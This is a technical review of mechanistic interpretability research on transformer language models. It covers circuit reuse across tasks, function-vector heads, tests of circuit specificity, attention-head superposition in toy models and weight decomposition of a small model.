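The change introduced no new errors. However, the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that GPT-2 Medium could have solved the task by itself. The result for the negative mover head is unsurprising because the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers directly makes them less likely.

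The effect of the inhibition heads on the mover heads is more informative. As in the IOI circuit, the mover heads in the colours task attended less to whatever the inhibition heads attended to. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the correct colour stayed high or rose. Their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The heads that had mattered most for copying before the change tended to gain the most from it, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

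This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, because two tasks can depend on the same head even if it does something different in each. The researchers used the IOI circuit to correctly predict how one group of heads would affect another in a new task. One inhibition head also affects the output directly, but too weakly to account for the gain in accuracy.

It's unclear why the model doesn't use its inhibition heads properly without help. Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question refers to arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the signal may be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. If so, a general operation can fail in a new task because its input arrives too late.

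### Tasks that share only the copying step

Some pairs of tasks have less similar circuits. In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Merullo and colleagues report essentially no overlap between the circuits for this task and IOI in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, 3 of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also appear in the IOI circuit, and 4 appear in the Colored Objects circuit. The MLP blocks do most of the numerical comparison, so the heads that select and copy names are of little use here.

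Recalling a capital city is an intermediate case. For "The capital of France is", early MLP blocks add information at the position of "France", and seven later heads extract the capital from it. Four of these are mover heads also used in IOI and Colored Objects, and they are the only shared components among the circuit's 16. The copying step is much the same as before, but the answer comes from the MLP blocks instead of the prompt.

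### Continuing a sequence

A shared operation can also calculate something new. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. In one prompt, Kyle was born in February, Bob in March and Grant in April, and the model has to give Madison's birth month.

Lan and colleagues removed components one by one and kept only those the model needed to maintain 80% of its performance. They measured performance by how far the logit of the correct next item exceeded that of the last item in the prompt. The three resulting circuits shared several heads. The researchers also found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 1,024 heads.

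| Model and head | Apparent role | Performance lost: numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4.4 | Detects neighbouring items in a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7.11 | Brings the sequence to the final position | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9.1 | Helps produce the next item | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, 5.25 | Detects neighbouring items in a sequence | 29% | 21% | 13% |
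| Llama-2-7B, 20.17 | Helps produce the next item | 57% | 40% | 27% |

To test what head 4.4 detects, the researchers mixed months in the right order with numerals in random order. The head linked the months to each other but did not link the numerals to each other. An earlier head, 1.5, linked the items within each group, which suggests that it detects items of the same type regardless of their order.

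The heads find the relevant items and bring them together, but the MLP block in layer 9 is probably mainly responsible for finding the next item. The researchers applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would predict at that stage. In most cases, the correct answer did not appear until after this MLP block, and removing the block reduced performance by more than 90%.

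Lan and colleagues then removed each task's full set of 80 to 100 components from Llama-2-7B and tried other kinds of prompt. The model failed on 96% to 100% of sequences that rose by 2, 3, 10 or 100, compared with 4% to 28% when they removed random components. It also failed on at least 98% of two-digit additions, compared with 33% after random removal. These results suggest that sequences and arithmetic share components. However, the sets were large and the researchers tested only prompts related to mathematics, so removing them may also have impaired performance on unrelated tasks.

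### Combining circuits that edit strings

Real language tasks rarely divide into clearly separate parts, so it is hard to predict what two circuits should share. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) avoided this problem by training a small model on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Some of these operations are closely related. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "repeat" returns it twice, and "echo" returns it with its last symbol doubled.

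Unlike the other models discussed here, the model has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Its circuits also consist of individual activations, not whole heads. They range from 13% of the model's activations for copy to 39% for prepend, which swaps the order of two strings.

The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of activations in both by the number in at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30. Pairs among the circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end scored between 0.36 and 0.42. Each of these three circuits uses about 16% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would score about 0.09. That baseline is somewhat too low, because the activations in a circuit tend to cluster in certain parts of the model.

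Running one operation's circuit on another's task gave a different picture:

- The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit never repeated one correctly.
- The reverse circuit succeeded on only 1% of swaps, despite its high overlap with the swap circuit.

The first result suggests that the ability to repeat a string includes the ability to copy it. Yet the repeat circuit contains only 42% of the activations in the copy circuit, so it may copy strings partly by other means. The second result shows that the overlap between circuits can be a poor guide to what a circuit can do.

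Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits. The repeat circuit got 6% of echo tasks right and the reverse circuit got none, but the merged circuit got 78%. Accuracy fell from 86% to 69% on repeat and from 96% to 10% on reverse. They take the gain on echo as a sign of some modularity. The gain may also come from restoring more of the full model, which can already do the task.

### Heads that carry a task from examples

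Mover heads copy an answer, but something has to determine which answer the task requires. This is especially important for in-context learning, where a model infers the task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. For instance, given several pairs of opposites followed by "big", it should produce "small".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small set of heads that carry information about the task to the end of the prompt. They first recorded each head's average output $\bar{h}^{\,t}$ on prompts for task $t$. Next, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer revealed the task. They then patched the average output into the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

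$$\text{effect of } h = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\; h := \bar{h}^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

They averaged this effect over many tasks and chose the heads with the highest scores. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they chose ten. Adding up those heads' average outputs for a task gives its function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \text{chosen heads}} \bar{h}^{\,t}$$

The same heads are used for every task, but each task has its own vector. Adding a task's vector to the residual stream on prompts with no examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. On another 34 tasks, average accuracy with the vectors was 46.1%. These figures include only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

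The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word X, it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the opposite of X. With the vector for opposites, it did so 68% of the time. Accuracy fell when the vectors were inserted in late layers, which suggests that they don't contain the answer and that later parts of the model have to carry out the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, chose function-vector heads by their average effect over 26 tasks, which favours general heads, and then removed them on 19 other tasks. Across 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, so the function-vector heads also matter on tasks that weren't used to find them. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector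 heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

There are other ways to choose the heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how far their output on a task departs from their average output on ordinary text. Seven to ten of the top ten heads stayed the same when the researchers repeated the ranking on different sets of prompts. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) chooses heads separately for each task, and the resulting vectors also carried a range of tasks over to prompts without examples. When Yin and Steinhardt added such vectors on prompts with shuffled answers, most models recovered most of their usual accuracy, but Pythia 2.8B did not.

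Searching for heads one task at a time can hide what the tasks share. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes this problem in research on contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly included a strong component that also worked for other relations.

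### General heads with specific outputs

A head can be important in many settings but produce a different output in each. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven concepts, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: English examples, examples in another language and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

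In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of a function vector for opposites depended on the format of the examples it came from. The researchers gave the model a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket. Yet patching outputs from one format into another identified the same heads. The heads serve several formats, but their outputs combine the concept with the format.

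Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs depend mainly on the concept. They found them in layers similar to those of the function-vector heads, but the top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. The concept heads' combined output raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format it came from. This output can strengthen a task already in the prompt, but it had little effect when the task was absent.

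Instructions such as "Translate the following word into German" can also specify a task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that instructions and examples produce function vectors through mostly different heads. They identify another group, "lexical task heads", by finding the words that each head's output promotes most strongly. On "The capital city of Japan is", one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "cities", which describes the kind of answer needed rather than the answer itself.

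On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same for instructions and examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of the ten words it promoted most described the task in at least 10% of prompts. Patching provides firmer evidence. Inserting the heads' outputs from either kind of prompt into a prompt with neither instructions nor examples helped the model perform the task, while inserting outputs from a related task did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of the model's performance on the task.

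Lexical task heads affect the answer through other heads that retrieve facts about the subject, such as "Tokyo" for Japan. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads favoured the correct answer. So the same retrieval heads can help answer different questions about a subject, depending on the task information they receive.

Similar tasks share many lexical task heads, but unrelated tasks, such as translation, often use different ones. The head that favours "cities" in prompts about capitals favours "companies" in prompts about who makes a product. Both outputs fit a single operation, naming the type of answer required, but the head could also have a separate rule for each task.

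## Whether a shared component means a shared method

Two tasks may share a component because they use the same method, or because every task needs that component. The circuits for name completion and Colored Objects share most of their attention heads, which suggests that the model copies the same way in both tasks. But a component that does basic processing of every token would appear in the circuit for any task, even if the tasks use different methods.

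In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does, as it should if the circuit is specific to that task.

### Six tasks and two kinds of circuit

The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true)"), the IOI name-completion task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. The five models were Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, all with between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

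For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every unit with two attribution methods. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced the first, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. It therefore misses fewer units because of a flat gradient than attribution patching does. The second, relevance patching (RelP), changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model, for example by treating attention weights as constants.

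The top 10% of units formed the circuit for that example. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of its example circuits. Li and Subramani did this once with components as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

### Reuse, necessity and specificity

Reuse measures how far the examples of a task rely on the same units. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, $S$ is the task's circuit and $n$ is the number of examples, then

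$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity measures whether removing the circuit does more harm than removing a control set $R$, which contains the same number and types of units chosen at random from outside the circuit. Let $\text{acc}(X)$ be the model's accuracy on 200 new examples after the researchers set the units in $X$ to zero, and $\text{acc}(\varnothing)$ its normal accuracy:

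$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R)-\text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with those of the other five tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses when the researchers remove task $B$'s circuit, then

$$\text{specificity gap of } A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

As an invented example, suppose a model gets 90% of additions right. Removing the addition circuit lowers this to 30%, and removing the control set lowers it to 75%. Necessity is (75 − 30)/90, or 0.5, so the circuit clearly matters. But if removing each of the other five circuits in turn lowers addition accuracy by 50, 55, 60, 60 and 65 points, the average drop is 58. The addition circuit's own removal causes a drop of 60, so the specificity gap is only 2 points. If the other five drops were 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points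 instead, the gap would be 45.

### Components recur, but they are not specific

| Circuit | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits do well on the first two measures. The same components recur from one example to the next, and removing them does much more harm than removing the control set. But removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits, by contrast, are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur across examples of the same task.

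The overlap between circuits helps explain this. The component circuits that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average, by the same measure used for the string-editing circuits. The neuron circuits barely overlap, except those for the two sets of science questions.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components that the overlap might hide. For each pair of tasks, they took the components that appeared in every example and separated those in both circuits from those in only one. Removing the components found in only one task's circuit generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

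Whole MLP blocks may account for much of this exception. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuit for every addition example contains all 28 MLP blocks, while the circuits for the hard science questions contain 17 on average. At least 11 blocks are therefore exclusive to addition in that comparison. Addition relies on parts of the model that other tasks can partly do without, but this does not show that it has its own attention heads.

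### Why smaller units recur less

In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The main advantage of features was that their circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

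The name-completion task shows how low reuse can arise. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features lowered the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

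A model may use one method throughout a task while the units involved change with the content. Two tasks with different vocabularies could likewise have separate neuron circuits even if the model solves them in the same way, because some neurons respond mainly to particular content, such as one programming language.

### The components that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in all six EAP-IG circuits. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. The researchers examined where the heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task:

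- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text, so it is probably inactive much of the time.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between that token and the body of the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.
- Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. It puts 34% on the digits in addition, and 47% on the names in name completion.

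Head 15.18 may be a general-purpose head, because it attends to relevant tokens in very different tasks, but its attention pattern alone is not enough to confirm this.

Each of the six circuits contains roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three heads are in all six. Most of what these tasks have in common is therefore in the MLP blocks.

### High reuse before a model can do the task

If reuse showed that a model had learned a method, reuse should rise as the model improves. Li and Subramani measured reuse in ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, saved during training on about 4 trillion tokens. They used 500 examples per task and a stricter rule, which required a component to appear in at least 95% of the example circuits.

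Component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, reuse was between 19% and 26% on name completion and lower on the other tasks.

For most of this run, the model performed near chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions, so the high reuse early in the run on those tasks can't reflect a working method. The reused components may be ones that process any text.

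The final stage of training used selected data and a falling learning rate. Accuracy on the colour questions rose from 38% to 98%, and reuse on that task rose to 30–33%. Reuse on name completion fell to 7%. These opposite changes make it hard to treat reuse as a measure of learning, although they come from only one small model.

### How much the test reveals about heads

Ablation is an imprecise test for these circuits because they contain a large share of the MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing the circuit disables most of the model's processing, so it would be surprising if the model could still perform any task. Only two blocks remain for a control set that should contain 24, which makes necessity hard to interpret for this model.

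Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with average activations in place of zeros and found almost the same pattern, with a component gap of 1.6 points under EAP-IG. This rules out the choice of zero as the main explanation, but the removed blocks were still the same size.

By comparison, the average neuron circuit in Gemma-2-2B contains 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Removing so little makes it easier to harm one task without harming others. When the researchers built the neuron circuits from the top 30% of units instead of the top 10%, the average gap across the models fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Part of the contrast between components and neurons may therefore come from how much of the model the researchers removed.

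These problems also complicate a comparison with the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues found between name completion and Colored Objects. They patched only the paths between heads and let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs, so the 78% covers only heads. Of the 29 heads in their name-completion circuit, 25 (86%) were also in the Colored Objects circuit.

Heads in Llama-3.2-3B seem to be shared much less. Its name-completion circuit contains about 39 heads and shares an average of 28 components with each of the other tasks. At least 14 of those 28 are MLP blocks, so on average no more than 14 heads, or 36%, are shared. The studies used different models, methods and tasks, but this suggests that not every pair of tasks would have a 78% overlap.

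Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also found more sharing between related tasks. For ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared circuits made of connections between components. Every circuit contained every MLP block. The median overlap between tasks was 0.11, but the mean was 0.27 among name completion, Colored Objects and a task about which box holds an object. Excluding the connections common to all tasks lowered the median only to 0.10, so the common MLP blocks do not explain all the sharing.

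The most direct evidence about heads comes from experiments that remove only heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) set random groups of heads to zero and measured accuracy each time. They then used a regression to estimate each head's contribution, assuming that only a few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up.

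Bair and colleagues found that removing five of the heads they had identified for a task reduced performance on that task by up to 60%, while largely sparing unrelated tasks. The tasks included mathematics, writing code and rhyming, in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They selected heads only by how much removing them harmed the target task, so the method did not guarantee that other tasks would be spared. They also found "universal heads", whose removal harmed many tasks at once.

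So some heads can matter more to a task than others, even though component circuits have low specificity. But the five task-specific heads are not a complete method, because the models performed poorly when the researchers kept those heads and removed most of the others.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

EAP-IG and RelP often select different components for the same task. Their component circuits have an average overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Their scores for the components on a given example are weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The choice of method can therefore affect whether two tasks appear to share a component.

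*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found unstable circuits in GPT-2 Small on name completion and the greater-than task even with exact interventions, so approximation error is not the only cause of instability.

Li and Subramani's main contrast holds under both methods, but the RelP results are weaker evidence for the conclusion about components. Ablating the RelP component circuits does little more harm than ablating their controls, so a small specificity gap is less surprising. The gap averages 5.4 points, but it is about 13 points in both Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

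### When one circuit can do another task

A better test of a common method is to run one task's circuit on another task, as in the string-editing experiments. Hanna and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small with two tasks: naming the country of a capital city and naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. They replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt. The two circuits shared 58% of their components. The category circuit recovered 61% of the capital circuit's performance on the capital task, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% of the category circuit's performance on the category task.

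*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit for one version of a task can fail on another version. Across 136 pairs of versions, the median overlap between the two circuits was 0.45 when neither worked on the other's version and 0.54 when both did. These figures are too close for overlap to be a reliable sign of a common method.

Different circuits can also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and the researchers varied only how common those tokens were in the training data. An automated search found different connections for rare and common tokens, which could mean that the models handle them differently.

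But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the other ranges. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search even returned different circuits when the researchers repeated it within one frequency range.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both the circuits and what they could do. They therefore think the Pythia circuits differ because a model has several routes for the same information and the search keeps only some of them.

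## One job spread over several heads

Later parts of the model receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so training shapes that sum and puts little constraint on how the heads divide it. But researchers usually describe a circuit as a list of heads and MLP blocks, which assumes that each head does something identifiable by itself.

Suppose two heads attend to the same tokens with the same weights $A_{ij}$, and their OV matrices are $O_1$ and $O_2$. Together they write

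$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,(O_1+O_2)\,x_j$$

When two heads attend identically, their combined output depends on their output matrices only through the sum $O_1 + O_2$. Adding a matrix to $O_1$ and subtracting it from $O_2$ leaves this sum unchanged, provided that both results stay within the rank limit for a head. One head could therefore copy names and the other dates, or each could do half of both jobs, without changing what the rest of the model computes. Real heads seldom attend identically, but those with similar attention patterns can still redistribute some of their work in this way.

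Researchers use the term attention-head superposition when a layer does more jobs than it has heads by spreading each job over several of them. A job spread over several heads isn't enough to show superposition, because a layer might also use three heads for one job when a single head can't carry all the information.

### Two heads that cancel

Researchers at Anthropic looked for attention-head superposition in small models trained on skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together determine the next one. For example, if 0 appeared earlier, 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. A head that attends to the 0 can't learn both patterns, because its OV circuit receives only the 0 and writes the same output whatever the current token is.

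Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes how two heads solve the problem together:

- Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete its pattern, such as 4 after 1.
- Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output.

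The two heads' outputs cancel unless the text contains a 0, in which case head 0's prediction remains. Two heads can handle many skip-trigrams in this way.

Anthropic had presented an earlier version of this task as an example of superposition, but after working out the algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain the term fit. The two heads compute one condition together, and each has an easily stated role. Trained models are less tidy because they divide the skip-trigrams between the heads.

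### The OV-coherent toy model

In *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) designed a task that is difficult because the answer depends on two earlier tokens at once, while the heads they studied attend to one token at a time. The current token is always 0, so a head never has to write different things for different current tokens.

The inputs are sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. In sequences that contain a pattern, the last token is 0 and exactly two earlier tokens are from 1 to 4. These two numbers determine the answer, regardless of their order. The same number can appear twice, so there are ten possible pairs, each with its own answer. The other sequences are random and contain no pattern to learn.

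A model with one layer and two heads solved the task perfectly. On a sequence that contains 3 and 4, it works as follows:

1. Each head has a fixed order of preference and attends to the highest-ranked token present. Head 0 prefers 2, then 3, 4 and 1, so it attends to the 3. Head 1 has the reverse order, so it attends to the 4.
2. Head 0 would have attended to a 2 if there had been one. Its attention to the 3 therefore rules out a 2, and its OV circuit favours the answers for pairs that contain 3 but not 2.
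3. In the same way, head 1's attention to the 4 rules out a 1, so it favours the answers for pairs that contain 4 but not 1.
4. The model adds the two outputs, and only one answer has support from both heads.

The table shows a simplified version in which each head adds 1 to the logits of the answers it favours and subtracts 1 from the others.

| Answer for the pair | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
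| 3 and 4 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Each of the other five pairs | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two heads' outputs reinforce each other on the correct answer and cancel on four of the wrong ones. This works for all ten pairs because the heads rank the tokens in opposite orders, so one head always attends to the token that the other ranks lower. Neither head's output identifies the pair by itself, so if a researcher ablated either head on this sequence, three answers would tie for first place.

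This is probably not superposition either. A single head can solve the task if its queries, keys and values have at least four dimensions. It can attend equally to both tokens and, for each one, raise the scores of the answers for every pair that contains it. The correct answer then gets a contribution from both tokens. Pairs of identical tokens, such as 3 and 3, need a small adjustment. Greenspan and Wynroe knew that one head could be enough, and one of them later accepted that interference between heads is not by itself superposition.

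Still, the two heads in their main example had five dimensions each, so either could have done the job alone, but training spread it over both. A layer may therefore spread a job over several heads even when one would be enough. The researchers also found that two heads with only one dimension each could solve the task. In that case the model needs both heads, since one such head can't keep four tokens apart.

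### Five jobs in two heads

A later experiment, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), comes closer to the strict definition. The researchers invented five jobs, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. Each head's pattern was a weighted mix of the five patterns, and its OV matrix was a mix of the five matrices with the same weights.

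Let $m_k$ be the pair of weights that job $k$ has in the two heads, $A^k$ its attention pattern and $O_k$ its OV matrix. Multiplying out the mixtures gives

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{k,l}(m_k\cdot m_l)\sum_{j} A^k_{ij}\,O_l\,x_j$$

The terms with $k=l$ are the five jobs. In the other terms, one job's attention pattern moves another job's information, with a strength that depends on how much $m_k$ and $m_l$ overlap. Five directions in a plane must overlap, but as with features in superposition, the interference is tolerable because the jobs are rarely active together and a final step sets negative values to zero.

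When the OV matrices were sparse, meaning most of their entries were zero, the trained model arranged the five jobs in a geometry much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. With dense matrices, the researchers tended to see no superposition.

The experiment shows that two heads can do five jobs with tolerable errors, but it gave the model the five attention patterns ready-made. A head in a real transformer has to form its pattern from queries and keys, and its softmax can't produce negative weights. The result therefore doesn't show whether a real layer would learn such an arrangement.

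### Gated attention blocks

Researchers have also tried to undo the interference. They designed a gated attention block, a new attention layer with twice as many heads as the original, and trained it to reproduce the original layer's output. Each new head $h$ has a gate for every pair of positions, which multiplies the attention weight by a number from 0 to 1:

$$g^h_{ij}=\min\!\big(1,\;\max(0,\;(G^h_Q x_i)\cdot(G^h_K x_j))\big)$$

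The matrices $G^h_Q$ and $G^h_K$ are extra learned weights in the new layer. A penalty discourages heads from opening their gates for the same pair of positions, and it is smaller for one fully open gate than for two half-open ones.

In one test, a model with four heads had learned five skip-trigrams, all beginning with 0. It handled four of them with one head each and spread the fifth over all four heads. In the gated version, which had eight heads, each skip-trigram depended on a single head, and the model still predicted correctly after the researchers removed any combination of the other heads. The method also worked on two more trained models and on models with hand-set weights.

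These models had only a few known patterns to separate. The penalty also works only when heads attend between the same two positions. The heads in the OV-coherent model attend to different tokens, so the penalty would not separate them. It also can't act on a job that spans several layers.

### Splitting the weights of a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from a real language model. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then divided its weights into parts without assuming that the parts should follow the boundaries between heads.

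They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c\,v_c^{T}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, so it reads along one direction $v_c$ and writes along one direction $u_c$. There can be more terms than the original matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is designed to find terms that are rarely needed.

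An auxiliary network assigns each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers then weaken the subcomponents according to their importance. A subcomponent with importance 1 must stay at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training penalises both high importances and any change the weakening causes in the model's predictions, so the network learns to give high importance to as few subcomponents as possible.

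The choice of which subcomponents to weaken matters. Suppose one adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would accept both. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues want the predictions to stay the same under every combination of removals. There are far too many combinations to try, so they sample some at random and use the gradient to search for the ones that change the predictions most, called adversarial ablations.

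This requirement also makes the method less likely to split one broad subcomponent of the model into many narrow ones. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

The main decomposition of the model's 24 weight matrices produced about 10,000 subcomponents that were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each token. These subcomponents only partly account for the model's behaviour. When the researchers kept only those with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A 20-step adversarial search changed the predictions moderately, but a 160-step search destroyed them.

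### Attention to recent tokens

Each layer of this model has six heads, and their query matrices together form one matrix with 768 outputs, 128 for each head. A single query subcomponent can therefore read one property of the current token and pass it to all six heads. The same applies to keys. In head $h$, the attention score becomes

$$s^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,d}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c\cdot R_{i-j}\,w^h_d\big)\,(z_d\cdot x_j)$$

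Here $v_c$ and $z_d$ are the directions that query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $d$ read, $u^h_c$ and $w^h_d$ are their outputs to head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so one condition can affect several heads with a different strength and range in each.

Bushnaq and colleagues focused on layer 1, the second of the model's four layers, which has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use. Most of these subcomponents have some weight in every head, and none is confined to a single head. The researchers call this weak evidence of shared computation, because a nonzero weight may have no effect.

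Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 interact most strongly when two tokens are close together, and they do so in most of the heads. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponents one at a time, removing 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends strongly to them, while removing any of the others made no visible difference.

This is causal evidence that the heads depend on a common part of the weights. But subcomponent 316 is important at 96.7% of tokens and 329 at 99.8%, so the pair supplies an almost constant preference for nearby tokens. If each head had its own constant preference, the method's penalty would favour describing them all with one subcomponent over using six that are always active. The ablation can't rule out separate preferences, since removing the combined subcomponent would remove them all at once.

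The researchers also compared what the heads carry over from recent tokens. The directions their OV circuits read from overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, while the directions they write to overlap about as much or slightly more. The effects are small, but they suggest that the heads mostly carry different information. One head can carry at most 128 independent directions out of 768, while the five heads that take part could together carry up to 640. On this view, the layer uses several heads to copy more of the previous token, which would spread the job without superposition.

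Each of these heads also does other work. Head 1 is the most typical previous-token head in the layer, yet it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Part of the rest goes to punctuation, line breaks and brackets, through an interaction between query subcomponent 316 and a different key subcomponent. The same interaction appears in almost every head, so this second job is also shared, though the heads cover different ranges. Head 4 attends to such tokens far back in the text, while heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back.

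Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "there is". Most of subcomponent 308's weight is in head 3, with some in head 5 and almost none in the other heads.

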